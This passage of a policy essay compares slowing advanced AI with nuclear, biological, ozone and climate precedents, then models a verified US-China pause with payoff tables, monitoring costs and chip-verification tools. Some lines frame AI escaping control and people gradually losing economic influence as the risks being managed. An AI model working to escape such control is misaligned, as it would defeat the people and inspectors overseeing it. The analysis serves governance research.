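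They were right, but Ord doubts that they were careful enough. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield five megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. German physicists had a similar worry about their own work, and Werner Heisenberg would not assure the armaments minister that a chain reaction could be kept under control.

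Developers of advanced AI have a harder version of this problem. The physicists faced one clear question that known physics could answer. Nobody has an equation that predicts whether a more capable AI system will escape control, and developers have to ask the question again with every new system.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. Most differences between AI and nuclear weapons support this view.

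| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fissile material from large, conspicuous plants | Chips in large data centres, plus data and know-how |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Copying a finished model costs almost nothing |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Useful in nearly every industry |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
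| Building and using | A bomb can sit unused for decades | A model is useful only when it runs |
| Attribution of harm | Satellites can see a missile launch, and scientists can often trace the material | It may be hard to tell who ran a model, or whether anyone meant the harm |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries nuclear power stations in exchange for giving up bombs because power stations and bombs are different machines, even if they share some materials. An AI model that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking into it, so a country that received the civilian benefit would often receive the dangerous capability too. A country that gave up advanced AI could also lose a large part of its future growth, whereas countries that gave up nuclear weapons lost no export industry.

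Nuclear deterrence relied on a gap between building a weapon and using it, which, as Hunter Ash argued, may not exist for AI. Attribution is a similar problem, because a threat to retaliate deters only those who expect to be identified. Such a threat would do little to prevent an accident, and nothing to prevent the gradual loss of influence on the direct route, where nobody in particular is to blame.

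Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear arsenals also have a natural stopping point, because more bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no such plateau in the strategic value of AI, which gives whoever is ahead a reason to keep going.

A few differences make AI easier to control than nuclear weapons. The great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's powers have more in common and better information. AI companies also sell their products to the public, so rivals can test much of what they have built, though not the models they keep in-house. But people in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while governments may have to agree on AI before anything comparable has frightened them.

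### Can chips play the part of uranium?

Governments that want to limit advanced AI need something they can count and withhold, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips. Very few companies can make the best ones, and the machines they use come almost entirely from one Dutch supplier. The data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Unlike papers and model weights, chips can't be downloaded. In these respects, they resemble fissile material, which was scarce and visible even after the basic science was public.

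AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how far its key input can be reduced. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a given bomb design, and engineering can lower it only so far. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has no known minimum and has been falling quickly. *reflections on making the atomic bomb* predicts that it will fall much further, arguing that each piece of data adds only a little information, so much more efficient methods should exist. With current methods, training a model a thousand times larger on a thousand times more data takes about a million times as much computation. If computation grew only in line with the data, it would rise a thousandfold. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, a limit on chips would constrain AI far less.

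The better comparison may be with uranium ore. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade supply, and Groves counted on this to hold the Soviet Union back. But low-grade ore was plentiful elsewhere, and uranium the Soviets found in Germany let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. They tested a bomb four years after the Americans. Control of the ore had probably delayed them, though much less than Groves expected.

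AI chips are most like fissile material before a model is trained. A country without enough of them will struggle to train the next leading system, and an attempt would be hard to hide. After training, the comparison mostly fails. A thief who stole a bomb design in 1950 still needed a uranium industry, but someone who steals a model's weights today needs only enough chips to run it. Limits on chips could help slow the development of more advanced models and restrict how many copies a new holder runs, but they can't reverse the spread of a model that others already have.

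## What biological research and industrial technologies show

Anyone who gets hold of a dangerous microbe can grow more of it. In that respect, biology resembles AI more closely than nuclear physics does. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some of their own experiments out of caution, while a government that had promised to give up biological weapons secretly expanded its work on them. Industrial emissions such as ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases harm everyone, no matter who releases them, much like the shared hazard in the race models. The industrial revolution is the best-documented case of machines taking over work that people and animals used to do.

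### How biologists paused their own work

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's group at Stanford was preparing to combine genes from a gut bacterium with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan through one of Berg's students, telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. Pollack feared that the virus's genes could end up in bacteria that live in people's intestines. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

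By 1974, new methods had made such work possible with DNA from almost any organism, even in less skilled laboratories. *Trust in Science* (2017) describes a letter that Berg and ten other scientists published that July, asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Many scientists protested, but all complied, in what the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

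The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
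| Low | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that stops air flowing out, organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

The participants placed the most hope in the weakened organisms, which they expected to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They also put off some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The rules were to be strictest at the start and change as evidence came in. Anthropic borrowed this approach from biology for its first safety policy, in which precautions become stricter as models become more capable.

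The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines, and institutions had to follow them to keep their NIH funding. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that companies were more rigorous than most universities, partly because they had more money to spend on safety.

### Why they could do it, and what it cost them

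Molecular biology was a small, mostly publicly funded field whose members judged each other's grant applications, and many of them knew each other. The funding explains why universities obeyed the guidelines, but not why everyone observed the moratorium, which nobody enforced. Grace attributes that compliance to informal social pressure. The moratorium also required little of scientists, since it stopped only a few types of experiment for about seven months. The organisers had kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

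On the last night of the conference, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA hurt someone. Observers thought the talk frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day. Many participants also wanted to set their own rules before politicians did it for them. They only partly succeeded. Fredrickson describes five years of angry hearings, draft laws and lawsuits before the dispute died down.

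Some scientists still worried that restraint would hold back research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. But no company yet had a product to lose, and no scientist could gain much more than a publication by breaking the consensus. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a similar consensus harder to reach today.

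In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments in the 30 years after Asilomar had caused no documented harm to public health. This makes Asilomar a weaker precedent, because scientists never had to choose between their careers and a permanent ban. Grace thinks it is unclear whether they would have halted a large part of their research if it had looked seriously dangerous. Researchers tended to believe that their own experiments were safe while doubting other people's. Even Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. In Tan's race model, frightened developers hurry because they too trust themselves more than they trust others.

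Voluntary restraint of this kind is rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI. Such efforts were more likely when the danger was salient, the field was small, government seemed ready to intervene, and journals and respected scientists supported them. Frontier AI meets several of these conditions, since a handful of companies lead it and prominent researchers have called for a slowdown. But those companies face commercial pressure that the biologists did not, and Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for disputes full of economic self-interest.

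### A weapons treaty without inspectors

The Asilomar scientists kept biological warfare off their agenda. Governments dealt with it separately in the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the conference. Nearly every country has joined the convention. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024) lists what it bans, including developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

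Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains why the treaty has no inspectors. The United States announced the end of its weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain then proposed a treaty that included on-site verification and a ban on weapons research. The Americans and Soviets removed both from the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its own programme.

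That programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme's factories could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war with the United States had seemed likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest of its kind any country has undertaken, and describes American intelligence about it as poor.

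In 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant, while the Soviets blamed tainted meat. Independent scientists confirmed the leak only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons*. The best evidence of the wider biological weapons programme came from the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, who defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, but talks on opening the Russian military's laboratories to foreign visitors broke down four years later.

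Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false hints that America still had a secret weapons programme. The Federation's summary suggests that this may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating, but Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that it did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Either way, like the Manhattan Project for most of its existence, the Soviet Union was competing with a rival that had stopped.

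Inspectors might not have caught the Soviets easily, because biological weapons programmes are harder to identify than nuclear ones and much of the equipment also has peaceful uses. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1994 until 2001, when the new Bush administration rejected it. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American officials had found 37 serious problems in the draft. They argued that inspections would miss cheats while burdening drug companies and exposing secrets about defences against biological attack. Other delegations thought the draft struck a reasonable balance.

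Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still discussing compliance and verification before a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned them that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

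Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since the treaty came into force. The treaty may deserve part of the credit, although biological weapons are also hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own people. It did much less to stop determined governments from developing these weapons. An AI agreement with the same record would fail if the main danger came from building a system, and not only from using it to attack someone.

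### One laboratory decides for everyone

Scientists can create a global risk without breaking any rule. In January 2018, David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues described in a published paper how they had synthesised horsepox, a virus closely related to smallpox. Horsepox does not infect people, but smallpox killed an estimated 300 million in the 20th century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep smallpox samples.

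The horsepox work had a legitimate purpose. Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for it (Imperiale, 2018, *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*). KPBS (2018) reported that Seth Lederman, the company executive behind it, wanted horsepox because it might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objected that publication would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox and get around the controls on the two official smallpox collections.

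Inglesby mainly objects to who made the decision. The university's biosafety officers approved the experiment, but traditional biosafety protects laboratory staff and the surrounding community from accidents. The main risk was that strangers anywhere could use the published information. Evans sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research, yet the committee heard about the work only after he had finished it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its sample of horsepox, so wider consultation might have made the synthesis unnecessary.

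Several people then asked the publisher not to print the paper, but its internal committee allowed publication. Inglesby thinks journals are a poor last line of defence, because a paper needs only one willing journal to be published.

Experts disagree about how much harm the horsepox synthesis paper could do. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall argue in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that this kind of work remains technically difficult even after publication, which rules out some would-be attackers. Some virologists saw no major advance in the paper, while a synthetic biologist who advises the World Health Organization said it described things he would not have known how to do.

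Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse. It may not have been one in the strict sense, since Evans could have been right about the risk. But one research group, its sponsor and one journal settled a question that concerned the whole world.

### A broken norm that held

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists had been discussing the danger of such editing for several years. *Trust in Science* compares the process to the one before Asilomar, with a published call for a ban followed by a large conference. In 2015, an international summit had called it irresponsible to go ahead with such editing until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui ignored this and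 worked largely in secret.

Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later wrote a ban into its criminal law. The breach therefore left the norm stronger, at least for a time. It helped that He Jiankui had announced the births himself, so he was easy to identify, and that he had gained almost nothing a rival would want to copy. The harm was also limited to a few children, which matters because punishing the first offender can strengthen a rule only if everyone else survives the offence.

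Breaking the norm has become more attractive. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes research with base editing, a newer technique that often works better than earlier ones. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients treated with gene editing can still pass their disease to their children. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (September 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The norm survived one rogue scientist, but safer methods and paying customers may make it harder to maintain.

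### Ozone: a treaty that worked

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs and which they later tightened to an almost complete ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals on the original list. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level in about 2066, and sooner elsewhere.

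Cutting CFCs was unusually cheap. Fairly few companies made them, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter of the world's supply, and the big producers could hope to sell the substitutes. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or about $3.6 trillion if other countries made cuts too. Cutting CFCs was therefore the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

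Other countries needed more persuasion. Poorer ones got ten extra years and a fund to help with their costs. Members also stopped trading the chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer countries to trade these goods with, so staying out became less attractive.

There was cheating, but atmospheric measurements made it detectable. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose unexpectedly after 2012, and researchers used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen again by 2019.

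AI also has few leading producers, but nobody can yet sell a substitute with the same benefits and without the danger. The nearest equivalent would be a cheap, dependable method of making advanced AI safe, though it would help only with the indirect route. The ozone case provides almost no evidence about people losing economic weight, because CFCs did not replace workers.

### Climate: many emitters and slow progress

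Governments have found it much harder to do something similar with greenhouse gases. Almost everyone burns fossil fuels or buys things made with them, so cuts affect the whole economy. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for rich countries. When the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared it with the Montreal Protocol, he used estimates from around 2000 that put Kyoto's cost to the United States at about $325 billion and its benefits to the country at about $12 billion. Later research has generally put the damage from climate change higher, but governments make decisions using the estimates they have at the time. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

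Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, but the United States has since left twice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two thirds higher in 2024 than in 1990.

The effort has had some effect. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, less than most projections before the Paris Agreement. Part of the improvement came from solar power, whose price fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. Government subsidies helped lower the price, and cheap alternatives to fossil fuels then made it easier for countries to cut emissions without trusting each other.

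Whether AI resembles the CFC case or the climate case depends on whom a government wants to restrain. A limit on training frontier models would apply to a few companies, as the limits on CFCs did, but a limit on how far ordinary firms delegate decisions to AI would affect most of the economy, as climate policy does. Slowing adoption is therefore likely to be politically harder than slowing development, which would make the direct route harder to prevent.

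Although societies depend heavily on fossil fuels, people have kept their economic influence. They still work in the economy, own its assets and vote on its rules.

### When output grew and wages lagged

Precedents for people losing economic weight have to come from machines that replaced labour. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of factory workers in the 1840s. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

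These figures imply a large shift in who received the gains. If labour's share of income had been 60% in 1780, it would have fallen to about 46% by 1840 and recovered to 54% by 1900. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both series use the same prices. Some workers did far worse than the average. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s, and power looms had eliminated most of their jobs by 1850.

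Historians dispute how long wages lagged and why. Wages rise earlier in Gregory Clark's figures than in Allen's. Machines were not the only cause, since war with France, expensive food and a fast-growing population also held down living standards. But even on a fairly optimistic reading, many people worked their whole lives without receiving much of the new wealth.

British industrialization supports the claim that AI could make a country much richer while most of its people gain little for decades. But it is a poor precedent for a permanent loss of control, because factories still needed workers, who could strike, join unions and eventually press for the vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove that need. If they are right, the recovery of British wages after 1840 gives little reason to expect a similar recovery with AI, because it relied on employers needing workers.

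### Are people like horses?

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines almost entirely replaced. According to Clark, Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules at the time of the First World War and about 3 million by 1960.

Demand for working horses collapsed long after steam power arrived. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but brought more goods and passengers to the stations, which created more work for horses at either end. The number of horses grew through most of the 19th century. Then lorries and tractors took over the short trips and the ploughing as well. An observer in 1890 could reasonably have concluded that a century of steam power had increased the demand for horses.

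Clark points out that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Suppose a horse's feed cost $1 a day and a tractor could do the same work for 60 cents. The owner would lose money by keeping the horse, even if feed were its only expense. People will always have a comparative advantage at something, meaning work that they give up relatively little to do. Economists often offer this as reassurance, but it does not guarantee a wage that anyone can live on.

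In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced, and others have disputed the comparison ever since. Horses provided little besides muscle power, while people can learn new kinds of work. People also want some services, such as childcare or live music, from other people. Unlike horses, people can own companies and vote for public pensions. Horses also had no control over how many of them were bred, and their owners chose to breed fewer.

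The ability to learn new work protects people only while AI cannot learn that work sooner and more cheaply. Demand for human company could support many jobs, though probably at lower wages than the jobs they replaced. Ownership and votes are the most important of these differences, but they protect people only while governments enforce those rights.

The comparison with horses is therefore most useful as a warning about wages. Even if machines raise demand for workers for a long time, that demand could fall suddenly once machines can do the remaining tasks. The comparison is a poor model of losing control, because horses never had control.

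### Comparing the precedents

The table below sets AI beside four of these technologies. "Biology" here means research on dangerous pathogens and their use as weapons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Greenhouse gases | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | Nine armed states | Many laboratories, few state weapons programmes | Few large producers, many users | Almost everyone, though a few countries emit most | Few frontier developers, many followers and users |
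| **Visibility of inputs** | High | Low, because the equipment has peaceful uses | Fairly high | High | High for large training runs, low for methods and copies |
| **Ease of copying** | Low | High for an organism, lower for the skill to use it | Moderate, because production takes a chemical plant | High | Very high once someone has the weights |
| **Gain from moving first** | Large | Uncertain for weapons, mostly prestige for research | Small for polluters, larger for makers of substitutes | Small | Possibly very large |
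| **Attribution of harm** | Usually possible | Often hard | Possible by region | Easy for total emissions, hard for a particular disaster | Often hard |
| **Reversibility** | States can dismantle bombs but not undo their use | Poor if a contagious pathogen spreads | Good, over decades | Poor for centuries | Good for a closed model nobody depends on, poor for released weights or deep dependence |

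A reader can easily pick from these columns to suit a conclusion, citing ozone to argue for an AI treaty or the Soviet weapons programme to argue that treaties are worthless. Biology alone provides examples for both arguments, since Asilomar and the Soviet breach belong to the same decade. The choice of rows also affects the comparison. A row for the availability of substitutes would set ozone apart from every other case, and a row for commercial value would make AI look more like fossil fuels.

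The historical record also cannot include the worst outcomes, because everyone who studies it lives in a world that has not had a nuclear war between great powers or an engineered pandemic that ended civilisation. And it contains very few cases. Even if five precedents were a random sample and three had turned out well, the true rate of success could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. These precedents are not a random sample, because people remember them for their dramatic endings.

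The table is therefore more useful for checking whether a particular remedy depends on a feature that AI lacks than for judging AI's prospects by how many cells it shares with each column. The Montreal Protocol depended on substitutes, and advanced AI has none yet. Asilomar depended on nobody in the field standing to make a fortune by going first.

All the precedents in the table bear on the indirect route, because uranium, microbes, refrigerants and coal don't make decisions. The industrial revolution comes closer to the direct route, since decisions passed from craftsmen to factory owners, but people still made them.

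## What would make a mutual slowdown hold

Even if two rival states both want AI to advance more slowly, each may gain by secretly continuing to advance its own. An agreement between them needs a limit that inspectors can measure, a way to detect a secret advance, a response to such an advance that both sides find believable, and a benefit to each side from staying in. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models such an agreement as a game between a leading country and a follower.

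Each country either pauses its development of more capable AI or advances. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic power is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one of them advances and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

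| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If countries can't detect cheating, a mutual slowdown is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that secretly advances while the other slows down gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, so both advance and each ends up with 1.0. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspectors.

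Detecting cheating helps only if the other country responds. A country that catches its rival cheating can keep waiting, which is worth 0.6, or restart its own programme, which is worth 1.0. It therefore restarts, and the cheating country also gets only 1.0. But if restarting were so dangerous that it was worth less than 0.6, the honest country would keep waiting and the cheating country would still get 3.2.

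Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint (2.5 instead of 1.0), and this gain has to outweigh the burden of inspections. A country that expected 2.5 from a race would have no reason to let inspectors in.

Inspectors also need a limit they can measure. If each side promised only to develop AI "responsibly", it could excuse its own conduct while accusing the other of breaking the agreement. A limit on the computation used in training is easier to check. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so inspectors can calculate that maximum from the number and speed of the chips without relying on the owner's account of how they were used.

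With enough monitoring, both countries can settle on pausing, but racing also remains an equilibrium, so the game resembles a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues likewise expect countries to keep racing until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

### Why the time to respond runs out

The response window is the time a country has to act after its rival starts cheating and before the breach becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so the leader has that long to notice the cheating and restart.

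Monitoring can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. If the follower has a 32% chance of getting caught within the window, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. If inspectors uncover cheating at an average rate of m per month, their chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance over a 12-month window requires an m of about 0.032, at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27m, which is 0.86 here, well below the gain of 1.5.

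New chips keep arriving during a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster. Inspectors then have less time to find the violation, which makes inspection more expensive.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
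| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains. The two amounts are equal 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. By then nobody has cheated and the leader's lead has not changed, so watching the capability gap would give no warning.

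The date moves a long way when Gan changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
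| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
| The leader would win 60% of the strategic power in a race | 2.9 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would not run out of time, because by month 31.8 of the proposed 36-month pause, the follower could no longer catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive. It lowers the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8% and reduces the shortest workable window to 5.44 months.

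A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond. But if it also means the leader would win most of the power in a race, the follower has less to gain from an agreement that freezes its position.

### What drives the figures

The clock follows from the growth in computing power, but its dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. He says there is no evidence on which to base the values assigned to survival and strategic power.

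The governments in the game also care only about average payoffs. A follower that cheated despite the monitoring would succeed 68% of the time. If the leader insisted on a 50% chance of catching it, the first day's monitoring alone would cost 1.56, more than the gain. Real governments might well insist on better odds than that.

The game counts a follower as the winner once it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, 3.6 months after restarting. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack. Gan also fixes the leader's own opportunity to cheat at 12 months. If that period shortened as computing power grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

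More danger doesn't always make the agreement last longer. The catastrophe risks in the game are lower than those in Gan's simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

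A mutual pause reduces risk more if the first country to finish developing advanced AI can end the danger from the other's programme. In that case, a two-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other programme carries on to completion, the same pause cuts it only from 99% to 79%.

### What inspectors could check today

A country could cheat by exceeding the limit in a declared data centre or by hiding a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) identified ten ways to detect such cheating, some of which need the country's permission or changes to its hardware.

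| Tool | What it can show | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Where large data centres are | States can use it now, without permission | What the chips are computing |
| Chip counts, site visits and cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Could start at once, given access | Chips that nobody declared |
| Location checks built into chips | Where each chip is, without a visit | Needs agreement on the hardware | What the chip is computing |
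| Audited training | That a declared training run kept to the rules | Needs new equipment in data centres | Training at hidden sites |

Counting chips is easier than confirming what they did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concluded that physical inspections to count chips could begin immediately if states let inspectors in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One verification scheme would require states to build special-purpose hardware and install it in the data centres.

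That effort had barely begun a year later. *Pacing the Frontier* said in July 2026 that the tools for a deliberate slowdown still didn't exist. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. It argues that a secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open ones. But in Gan's example, a follower catches up with a halted leader within a year by copying most of what it needs, even though its own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. A small hidden project might catch up the same way during a pause, especially if everyone had to publish their research.

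### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors have to see enough to be sure a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the knowledge to attack it. Sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions, and the states go on arming even though both would prefer a limit. The nuclear inspectors proposed in 1946 would have faced this problem.

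An AI inspector would learn where a country's data centres are and perhaps how to break into them. Training records could also reveal methods that help a lagging rival catch up.

If opening up to inspectors in Gan's example gives each country a security loss of 0.5, whether or not anyone cheats, only 1.0 of the gain is left to cover monitoring. Cooperation then ends around month 6 instead of month 18.9. If the loss exceeds about 0.64, the agreement can't start.

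Special-purpose hardware could ease the problem by reporting only whether a training run kept to the limit. But both sides would have to trust the device, and the country hosting it would worry that it was also being used to spy.

### Plan A and three alternatives

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, but inspectors count the chips, training happens only in audited data centres, and research is open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that the aim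 is to avoid the risks that would keep people from enjoying AI's benefits.

A five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but Plan A includes a remedy for the growth in computing power. If the deal breaks down, the parties would destroy the chips they have added since it began. To make this possible, rivals would hold kill switches for each other's new data centres, or the data centres would be built in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A party that cheated would then lose much of what it had gained over the extra years. The remedy works only after someone has detected the cheating, and only on chips within reach.

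In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Without the ban, more efficient methods would gradually weaken the limit on training.

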